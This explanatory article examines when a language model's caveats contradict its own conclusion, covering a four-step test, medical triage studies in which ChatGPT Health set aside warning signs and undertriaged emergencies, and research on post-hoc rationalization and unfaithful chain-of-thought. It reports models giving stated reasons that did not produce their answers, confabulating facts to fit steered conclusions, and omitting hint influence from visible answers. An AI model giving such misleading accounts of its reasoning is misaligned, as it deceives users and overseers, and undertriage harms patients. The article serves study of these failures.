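# When a Model's Caveats Contradict Its Conclusion: Causes and Value as an Error Signal

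## What does it mean for a caveat to refute the conclusion?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer a question with a main point and some qualifications. Now and then a qualification is strong enough to overturn the main point, and yet the main point stays in place. Here is an invented example, a reply to a baker who wants help paying for a new oven:

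> Apply for the Harrow Valley Small Business Grant this week. It covers up to £8,000 of equipment, and a bakery with four staff is well inside the size limit.
>
> Notes: Award amounts vary from year to year. The scheme closed to new applicants last month.

The advice to apply is the answer's headline, which is its main claim or recommendation, wherever it appears in the text. Both sentences under "Notes" are caveats, meaning hedges, limitations, risk notes or asides that qualify the headline. The remark about award amounts doesn't change the advice, but the remark about the closing date is a defeating caveat because, if it is true, the recommendation is wrong. When the headline is a statement of fact, a defeating caveat is one that, if true, makes the headline false. A response contains a headline–caveat conflict when it asserts both a headline and a defeating caveat and withdraws neither.

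The grant answer's advice to apply presumes that somebody is accepting applications. The answer never says "the scheme is open", so strictly speaking, none of its sentences contradicts another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces this kind of presumption to early work in artificial intelligence by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They used the term "qualification problem" for a reasoner's need to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of prerequisites holds. The doctoral thesis *How to Guide with Words* draws on the philosophy of language to make a similar point about moral advice. It treats advice as a directive, an utterance that aims to guide the hearer for the hearer's sake, and holds that its success depends partly on conditions in the context. If such a condition doesn't hold, the advice fails, even if every factual sentence around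 it is true.

The encyclopedia entry also covers the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the stated grounds support the conclusion in the case at hand. Suppose the notes had stated that the size limit came from another grant's web page. That would undercut the advice, but the baker might still qualify, and the advice would then be right by luck. Defeating caveats, as defined above, are rebutting defeaters, because an answer cannot be right if its defeating caveat is true.

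### Caveats that only resemble a refutation

Most caveats do not undermine the conclusion, and some are almost automatic. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers from 41 models, found that 85% of 35,055 responses recommended consulting a professional. The rate was 95% when the question came from a patient or caregiver and 66% when the same case came from a clinician. A disclaimer about not being qualified appeared in 91% of responses from Qwen 3.5 Plus, but in fewer than 2% of responses from each of 21 other models. Because these caveats depend so much on who asks and which model answers, they are poor evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

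The caveats most often mistaken for refutations express only ordinary uncertainty. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, counts "Might not be available" as a limitation on confidence. A product that might be unavailable can still be the right one to buy, but a caveat such as "The maker discontinued it in March" would refute the recommendation.

General admissions of error are slightly harder to assess. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) considered an author who believes every statement in a book but also believes that at least one of those statements is false, because earlier books needed corrections. These beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively proposed that each belief is rational on its own, though the whole set is not. Similarly, when a long chatbot answer ends with "some of these details will be out of date", the admission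 doesn't identify which statements are wrong, so it defeats none of them. This defence weakens as the number of statements falls, and if there is only one, "at least one statement here is false" denies it.

A caveat that limits scope means the conclusion applies to fewer cases. If the grant notes had included "sole traders only", the advice would still hold for sole traders, and the caveat would refute it only if the baker had already mentioned running a limited company. An open correction, such as "ignore the advice above, the scheme has closed", withdraws the conclusion, so the caveat no longer conflicts with anything. A balanced answer that gives reasons for and against applying without choosing has no conclusion to refute, even if those reasons conflict sharply.

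### A test in four steps

These distinctions lead to a procedure that a reader can apply to the text alone:

1. Extract the headline and write it as one sentence, including any conditions the user gave. If the answer has no headline, stop.
2. Assume that the caveat is true, whether or not it is.
3. Ask whether the headline can still stand under the same conditions. For a claim, this means asking whether both statements could be true. For a recommendation, it means asking whether someone with the user's aims, who accepted the caveat, would still have good reason to follow the advice.
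4. Check whether the answer withdraws either statement. If it withdraws neither, and the headline failed at step 3, the answer contains a headline–caveat conflict.

Four more invented cases show where the work gets done.

| Answer | If the caveat is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932. Builders laid its first stone in 1935." | The headline is false | Conflict |
| "Take the 9.40 train, which reaches the airport at 11.00. Check-in for your flight closes at 10.30." | Every sentence can be true, but the traveller misses the flight | Conflict |
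| "Dogs travel free on this ferry. The rule covers foot passengers." | The headline holds for foot passengers | Limit of scope, unless the user is driving |
| "Send form A. Correction: the office replaced form A in May, so send form B." | Form A is the wrong form | No conflict, because the answer withdraws the headline |

A search for contradictory sentences would miss only the train case. The timetable and the check-in time are compatible, and they refute the advice only because the traveller wants to catch the flight. Since refutation can depend on what the person wants, step 3 is a matter of judgement for many recommendations. A three-hour battery life refutes the advice to buy a laptop if the buyer works on trains all day, but it is only a drawback if the buyer has a desk and a socket. Careful readers could disagree about buyers between these extremes.

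Even for factual claims, step 3 needs a standard looser than logic. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together, rather than only when no possible world makes both true. In one of its examples, one sentence reports that police defused some rockets at a plant, and the other reports that 100 people were injured. No word in one sentence negates a word in the other, so the reader has to work out that defused rockets do not go off.

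They also required that both sentences concern the same event, since saying that Pluto's moon has a small diameter doesn't contradict saying that Titan has a large one. The phrase "under the same conditions" in step 3 sets the same requirement. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses that phrase in its definition of contradiction for visible answers.

When an answer reports someone else's claim, Step 1 requires the reader to identify what the answer itself asserts. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses the label "transparent disclaimer" for a summary that gives a study's impossible probability and adds a separate note that the figure contradicts probability theory. The summary's conclusion is that the study makes this claim, which is still true if the note is right. de Marneffe and colleagues would mark the figure and the note as contradictory because they wanted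 to expose disagreements between sources, but the question here is whether an answer contradicts itself.

### What the order of the text can show

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, compare the process to a typewriter. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

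P(x₁, …, x_T | prompt) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it. So if it wrote the grant answer in a single pass, the sentence about the closing date cannot have caused the earlier advice to apply, though the advice may well have influenced that sentence. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call a response "predict-then-explain" when the model gives its prediction before its explanation, and "explain-then-predict" when the explanation comes first. Advice followed by notes is in predict-then-explain order. An answer that puts the closing date first and the advice last needs a different explanation, since the model had already written the decisive sentence when it gave the advice.

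When a caveat follows the conclusion, its text can't have caused the conclusion. But the model may already have had the fact behind the caveat available, and the words a model plans to write can influence earlier ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found internal features for "accountant" that led a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to write "an" before the noun. When they suppressed those features, the model chose "an" less reliably. This ability looks short-range, though, since even the large models they studied seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

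Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations) to predict upcoming tokens in general text. The probes did no better than a baseline built on word frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead. A model therefore probably does not pick the exact words of a note several sentences before writing it. A probe for exact tokens does not show whether the underlying fact is active that early.

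Diffusion language models do not generate text from left to right. They start from a block of placeholders and fill it in over several passes, in no fixed order. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, tracked when each token became permanent. In 73.9% of its responses to a set of competition mathematics problems, one such model, with room for 512 tokens, fixed its final answer before the midpoint of the reasoning printed above it. The order of text on the page therefore does not show which part came first in these models, or in any product that drafts an answer and then revises it.

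Reasoning models weaken the inference, and this matters more in practice because they are so widely used. As *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, such a model writes a reasoning trace between special markers and then writes the answer. The trace comes before both the headline and the caveat, so if the closing date appeared in the trace, the model had it in context when it wrote the advice. A reader can't tell this from the order of the visible answer. The model may also have copied the headline from the trace.

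Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write a reasoning trace from one version of a passage and then answer when the prompt contained a conflicting version. Models that continued directly from their own trace repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of these conflicts. On ordinary questions, the last line of the trace alone preserved nearly all of the accuracy that the full trace gave for two of the models. The conclusion a user reads could therefore come from a line of the trace that the user never sees.

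### Consistency, faithfulness and correctness

A headline–caveat conflict is a failure of consistency, meaning that parts of the text don't fit together. Santano (2026) points out in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* that consistency can be judged from a transcript alone. The paper's method sorts mismatches between reasoning and answers into six subtypes.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer. Determining this takes experiments or evidence from inside the model, because rereading the explanation is not enough. In one test that Siegel and colleagues build on, the experimenter inserts a word into the question. If the insertion changes the model's prediction and the explanation omits the word, the explanation is unfaithful.

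Correctness is agreement with the world, and Santano explicitly says that a consistency check does not measure it. The grant answer shows that correctness, consistency and faithfulness are separate properties. Deleting the note about the closing date would make the answer consistent, but it would still be wrong if the scheme has closed. If the note stayed and the scheme had reopened yesterday, the answer would be inconsistent but its advice would be good. And if the model recommended the grant only because the baker sounded keen on it, the sentence about the size limit is unfaithful, even though it may be accurate and consistent with the rest of the answer. The conflict does establish that the caveat is false or the headline is wrong, but not which.

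Much of the research on such mismatches concerns traces, so its findings should be applied to visible caveats with caution. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. For the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint, Young searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. The share of trace-only mentions ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

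Keyword matching is imprecise, and a hint influences the answer rather than refuting it. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of what appears in the trace is left out of the answer. A caveat that refutes the conclusion and appears in the answer is unusual because it was not left out. The rate at which traces contradict answers is not an estimate, high or low, of the rate at which answers contradict themselves.

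A trace may also appear to contradict the answer because the visible text is only a summary. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that some providers show only a paraphrased summary of a hidden trace. In 434 of the 697 incorrect traces it examined, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number that the model returned.

A headline–caveat conflict could have several causes. The model may settle on a conclusion before it writes any reasoning, which makes the reasoning a post-hoc rationalization, a justification that played no part in producing the conclusion. It may recall either the headline or the caveat as a stored answer or stock phrase, and work out the other from several facts. It may have learned the decisive fact well enough to state it, but not use it in computing the recommendation. Or training, a fixed answer format or pressure from the user may favour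 a confident opening and a list of risks, whether or not the two agree.

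## Where has this been observed, and how often?

No one seems to have published a count of how often caveats contradict conclusions in ordinary chatbot answers. The available evidence is one well-documented medical case and a few rates for similar failures. The medical case comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions.

### A warning sign explained away

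In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the product handles triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios across 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood tests. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading remark (such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious), and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance.

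The prompt was to give an explanation, a confidence rating and one of four levels of care. Level A meant staying at home and watching the symptoms, B an appointment in the next few weeks, C an appointment within a day or two, and D going straight to an emergency department.

Three physicians independently set the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. For four vignettes they accepted only level D. ChatGPT Health chose level C in 33 of its 64 responses to those four (51.6%). This is undertriage, a recommendation less urgent than the case requires. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

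The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. One version of the vignette added measurements, including slightly raised carbon dioxide in his blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health's explanation included the warning "CO2 mildly elevated, an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then downplayed it with "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and "still speaking in full sentences".

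The conclusion in such a response is the advice to see a doctor within a day or two, and the caveat is the remark about ventilation. The reassurance leaves that remark standing but gives a reason to treat the sign as less than decisive. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject that reason. In their view, no experienced clinician would delay care for a patient whose carbon dioxide is rising. If they are right, the caveat is reason enough to reject the conclusion.

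The paper does not report how many responses contained both the warning and the reassurance, but its figures allow a rough upper limit. Only the asthma version with measurements mentioned carbon dioxide, and ChatGPT Health undertriaged it in 13 of 16 responses. The other 15 asthma errors came from the symptoms-only version, so they cannot contain the carbon dioxide warning, though they may contain others. All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with blood tests. In that case the model identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis and still recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. So at most 18 of the 64 emergency responses raised the carbon dioxide or ketoacidosis warning and then set it aside.

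The 51.6% figure has other limits. The four emergency vignettes came from just two scenarios. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), they found no undertriage in 128 responses. When the physicians accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose C 72.7% of the time, so some of the asthma errors may reflect a slightly higher threshold for sending people to hospital. The researchers also acknowledge that the prompt forced a single choice from four levels, so the test could not capture the mixed plans that a chatbot might otherwise offer.

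The order of the text doesn't help us work out what happened, because ChatGPT Health ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini, which produced a hidden trace before the visible explanation and the chosen level.

The study also tested prompts about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version, but in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal blood tests. The omission is alarming, but a missing banner is not a caveat, so these responses do not add to the count of conflicts.

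### OpenAI's reply and a rerun with free-text answers

Medical Economics reported that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study did not reflect typical use, because patients can answer follow-up questions and add context over several turns. The company added that availability was still limited while it worked on safety and reliability, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, which CBS News covers in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* The January responses may therefore not describe the current product.

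The objection about follow-up questions is relevant to estimating how often real users would end up with bad advice. It is less relevant to the asthma quotation, because the patient had already supplied the carbon dioxide reading and the model had interpreted it.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the released vignettes on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used only the baseline form of each vignette, without the misleading remarks or obstacles.

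The six models undertriaged the four emergency vignettes in 16.7% of responses to the original prompt, and in 35.4% when the researchers kept the wording but removed the required answer format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words, the models undertriaged in 50.0% of free-text answers and 20.8% of answers limited to one letter.

The answers behind the 50% differed in kind from those behind the original result, although the figure looks like a replication. A typical reply to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis, that they should check their glucose and ketones immediately and get seen that day, and that they should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. Two language models assigned a level to each reply's main recommendation, leaving out advice that depended on further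 findings, and scored replies like this one as level C.

Such a reply contains no headline–caveat conflict. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is compatible with "get seen today" for a patient whose ketones turn out to be normal. The caveat would defeat the headline only if the patient had already reported high ketones. A reader who thinks any suspicion of ketoacidosis calls for hospital would still object to the plan, but the plan is consistent. By a keyword count, about 60% of the 720 free-text replies tied more urgent care to information the model did not have. A count of undertriage can therefore rise because models give more conditional advice.

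The asthma vignette with measurements is a better place to look for real conflicts because the patient supplied the readings. The rerun is mildly reassuring, since all six models sent him to the emergency department in every run with the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had undertriaged him in 13 of 16 responses. When the models answered in free text, four or five of 12 replies recommended something less urgent than the emergency department, depending on the judge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not report whether those replies mentioned the raised carbon dioxide.

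A physician on the team, who audited a sample of the replies, disputed the standard itself and did not accept that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. This is one doctor's opinion against the agreement of three, but it affects 28 of the 33 original errors. If the auditor is right, the carbon dioxide reading was a real warning that a prompt appointment could deal with, and the best-known example of the pattern is an uncomfortable caveat rather than a contradiction.

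### Newer models on respiratory emergencies

In the November 2026 benchmark *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues avoided the forced choice by asking ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 only for clear and concise answers to a patient. They used 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which described emergencies that needed immediate care.

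Two respiratory physicians scored each answer without knowing which model had written it. They gave separate scores for the warning signs it named and the urgency of its recommendation. If an answer contained several conditional recommendations, they scored the one that matched the symptoms in the question, which addresses the problem that conditional plans caused in the rerun. The counts below are for the 50 emergency questions in the first of two rounds.

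| Model | Named every essential warning sign | Undertriaged | Acceptable on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 44 | 4 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 | 8 | 34 |
| Grok 4.1 | 34 | 11 | 29 |

Xiao and colleagues report these as separate totals, so the published data cannot show whether any answer named every essential sign and still undertriaged the patient. The totals do limit how many answers could have done so. An acceptable answer had to name every essential sign and recommend urgent enough care. ChatGPT-5.5 named every sign in 44 answers, of which 39 were acceptable and five failed on another criterion. It undertriaged only four patients, so at most four answers named every sign and undertriaged. The same reasoning gives a maximum of five each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The true number could be zero for all three models, because each had enough answers with missing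 signs to account for all of its undertriage.

Those ceilings apply only to answers with a complete list of signs. An answer that named one decisive sign, missed another and told the patient to wait would also contradict itself. Including such answers, at most 8%, 16% and 22% of the three models' answers to emergency questions could contradict themselves in this way, because those are the models' undertriage rates.

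The physicians scored both properties for every answer, so cross-tabulating their ratings would show how often answers with a complete list of signs also undertriaged. Another 2026 benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, also omits this cross-tabulation. It reports warning-sign recognition out of 60 answers per model and undertriage out of 90.

### Rates from related settings

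The oldest relevant rates are for correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, gave models short sentences and asked whom a pronoun referred to. In one sentence, a guard was a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model reasoned that the guard admired the writer's novels, but answered that "he" meant the guard.

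One study reported that about 30% of GPT-3.5's answers on one dataset were self-contradictory, but most of those cases had the reverse problem: faulty reasoning led to the right answer. The study's breakdown of a larger sample, with 353 questions per condition, separates the two. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer in roughly 9% of responses when the right reading went against a gender stereotype, and in about 3% when it followed one. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the figures were about 22% and 3%.

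Even these rates probably overstate outright conflict. In most of the cases the reasoning was incomplete. It described the sentence correctly but never connected the description to a person. Many of these responses contain nothing that refutes the answer. The models are also long out of date.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring the rate directly, because it covers only the answer the user sees and discards any separate reasoning trace. They gave 2,415 questions about images to 25 models, each with its thinking mode on and off. A separate model flagged answers that kept two incompatible claims without resolving them. On average across the 50 combinations of model and mode, it flagged 2.74% of answers.

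Rates varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, by far the smallest model in its series, had rates of 26.87% without thinking and 34.49% with it. Excluding that model lowers the average to about 1.6%. GPT-5.5 had rates of 0.75% without thinking and 0.14% with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 had rates of 1.18% and 0.44%.

Several features of the benchmark pull these numbers away from an everyday rate:

- Wang and colleagues chose prompts that tend to expose bad responses, and they state that the results do not measure how common the failures are in deployment. This probably makes the rate too high.
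- When a contradiction appeared inside leaked reasoning, the judge counted it as a leak and not as a contradiction, which makes the rate too low.
- On a separate set of answers labelled by people, only 53.7% of the judge's contradiction flags were correct.

The last point allows a rough correction. If precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged, then

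true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

With a precision of 0.54, about 1.5 percentage points of the 2.74% would be real contradictions, not counting those the judge missed. But the labelled set had a high proportion of failures, and precision usually drops when real cases are rarer, so even 1.5 points may be too high.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) examined about 65,000 reasoning traces from six models that answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, in six languages. They translated the non-English traces into English, cut off the final answer, and had a language model choose the option that the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if this choice differed from the original answer or if the reasoning did not settle on any option.

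Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.1% of English traces were inconsistent, compared with 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean traces. Among wrong answers, the ranges were 3.4% to 12.9% for English and 18.0% to 28.1% for Korean. Translation errors could explain part of the gap between languages. The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. It matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 test cases, so its own mistakes could account for a good part of a 1% to 3% rate.

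### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies count different things, and each includes cases that are not headline–caveat conflicts.

| Study | What it examines | What it counts | Cases that do not fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | A response to an emergency vignette | A level of care below the physicians' level | Responses that mention no warning sign |
| Xiao and colleagues | A free-text answer to a patient's question | Advice less urgent than the reference level | Answers that missed the danger entirely |
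| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning plus an answer about a pronoun | Correct reasoning with a wrong answer | Reasoning that stops before any conclusion |
| Wang and colleagues | A visible answer about an image | Two incompatible claims, neither withdrawn | Contradictions between minor details |
| Ovalle and colleagues | A trace with its final answer removed | Reasoning that does not lead to the answer | Traces too thin to support any option |

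These counts also leave out cases that belong. Wang and colleagues' definition requires incompatible claims about the same thing, so it would probably exclude advice to catch a train that arrives after check-in closes. Counts from safety-evaluation transcripts, or from agents that act against their own findings, would use still other units.

Converting everything to a common definition would not be enough, because the mix of requests matters as well. If ordinary use consists of several kinds of request, the overall rate is

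overall rate = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests of kind k, and rₖ is the share of answers to them that contain a conflict. The studies provide rough stand-ins for a few values of rₖ, usually for kinds of request that the researchers picked because models struggle with them. They provide no values of wₖ at all. Suppose that one request in 1,000 describes a medical emergency, and that 28% of the answers contain a conflict, which is the ceiling of 18 in 64 from the ChatGPT Health study. Those answers would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. They could still be the most harmful conflicts of all, which is a good reason to report rates by subject and not only as a total.

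### What a direct measurement would need

To measure this directly, researchers would start with a random sample of real requests across many subjects, not selected for difficulty. The unit would be one complete response as the user saw it. For longer conversations, they would have to decide in advance whether to judge the first reply or the whole exchange, since a model may withdraw bad advice later.

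Two readers would then independently apply the four-step test to every caveat in each response, with specialists for subjects such as medicine. The study should report how often the readers disagree. The dispute over the asthma cases suggests that some disagreement would remain however careful the instructions were. Conditional caveats need their own label to record whether the user's message had already met the condition.

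A separate group, unaware of the conflict labels, should check whether each headline and caveat is true. Otherwise the study would show how often conflicts occur, but not whether they help to find wrong answers.

Studies should report how often caveats contradict the main conclusion, both as a share of all responses and as a share of responses that contain a main conclusion and at least one caveat. A model that stopped adding caveats would lower the first rate without becoming more reliable.

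The sample would also have to be large. If 1% of responses contain a conflict, a sample of 1,000 would yield about ten, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 responses. To reduce the work, software could screen all of them, and people could label only the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how many conflicts the software missed.

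## Is the conclusion settled before the rest is written?

One explanation for headline–caveat conflicts is that a model settles on its conclusion early and writes the rest to support it. In the grant example, the model would have settled on "apply" first, then written the sentence about staff numbers because it suited that advice. Under this rationalization hypothesis, the model represents an answer before it writes any reasons, and the text it then writes depends on both that answer and the question.

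Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence in a setting where it is deliberate. Developers sometimes give a model a question and a finished answer, and ask for reasoning that connects the two, which they then use as training data. The researchers compared the model's uncertainty about each token of that reasoning with and without the answer in view:

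anchoring = (1/T) ∑ₜ [ H(rₜ | Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) ]

Q is the question, A is the answer, and r₁ to r_T are the reasoning tokens. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one next token is possible. High anchoring means that the answer strongly influences the reasoning. When the researchers told the model to hide the answer until the end, the reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but anchoring rose. So a reader can't rule out rationalization just because the reasoning never mentions the conclusion.

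Ordinary users don't hand the model an answer, so the hypothesis requires that the model has already formed one by itself.

### Evidence from changed prompts

The idea gained support in 2023 from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models often changed their answers and wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the added feature, so the stated reasoning alone could not explain those answers.

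In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning, after each sentence and checked what the model would answer from there. If the answer no longer changes after some point, the conclusion was probably settled before the remaining sentences were written. They warned that such reasoning can still be faithful, because a model may reach an answer for good reasons and only then write them down.

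A third paper from that year, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by Zhang, Press and colleagues, examined cases where a model states its answer before explaining it. A model that opened with a wrong answer often then made false claims to support it. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, the same model could recognise many of them as false. This suggests that the opening answer, rather than ignorance, caused many of the later errors.

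*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) examines a well-known case in which several models claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Every wrong response Xie saw gave its answer in the first sentence. Claude got the comparison right under an ordinary prompt, but wrong when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. In a larger test with four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, answer-first and reason-first prompts led to the same choice on 65.8% to 90.2% of questions. Some of the disagreement would probably occur even without a change in order, because models can answer differently each time.

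Neither giving reasons first nor answering first was reliably better. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.1% with reasons first and 76.4% with the answer first. On TruthfulQA, which is about popular misconceptions, it scored 65.6% with reasons first and 69.0% with the answer first. An early answer is therefore not in itself a sign of error, but it causes trouble when the question needs reasoning that the model has not done.

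### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Prompt experiments show only that an answer doesn't depend much on the written reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the models. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of two-option question, including whether a sentence about sport was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from a few premises.

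Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon. At that point the model has read the question but has written nothing. They let the model finish, then sorted 500 training examples by whether its final answer was yes or no. The probe is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and a new example's score is the cosine similarity between its activations x and that difference:

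w = μ_yes − μ_no  score = cos(x, w)

They judged the probe by its AUC, the chance that a random example ending in "yes" gets a higher score than a random one ending in "no". The AUC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. The table averages the results for the five models and compares them with how much written reasoning improved accuracy.

| Task | Mean AUC before reasoning | Mean accuracy gain from reasoning |
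|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

On three of the four tasks, then, the model's state before it writes its first word usually predicts its final answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning can still change an early answer. When the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a small error implying the opposite answer, the models changed their answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions.

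A probe can pick up information that has no influence on the answer, so Cox and colleagues also tried to change answers by steering. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of the probe direction to its activations at every token:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. The probe direction changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models.

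The responses with changed answers show most directly what a model writes around a conclusion that is not its own. In some, the model made up a fact that fitted the conclusion, which the researchers call confabulation. When pushed to call a sports sentence plausible, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, which they call non-entailment, the reasons were still true, but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

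In a random sample of 200 of these responses, a language model labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled another 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, a pattern the researchers link to reasoning that breaks down under strong steering. On a second run, the model gave the same label 81.5% of the time, so these shares are rough.

The steering also continued while the model wrote the final answer. The researchers acknowledge that some answers may therefore have changed because steering pushed the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no", and not because an early belief carried through. The results were also much weaker for the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Its probe exceeded an AUC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the control did. Reasoning models may make more of the decision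 in the trace itself, so it is risky to apply the small-model results to today's leading systems.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Steering forces a conclusion on the model from outside. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalization without steering. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions where one correct answer was yes and the other was no, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

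One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat. The reason given in one response was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model still answered no, incorrectly, in 126 of 200 responses. One of these placed both locations correctly but then included the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

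The researchers sampled ten responses to each question and used three criteria to flag a pair:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The right answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

These criteria separate a systematic preference from random mistakes. In tests of models that are now old, they flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were far lower for models that write a long reasoning trace before answering, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. A much larger budget slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, because the model declined fewer questions for lack of information and sometimes invented reasons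 for a yes or a no.

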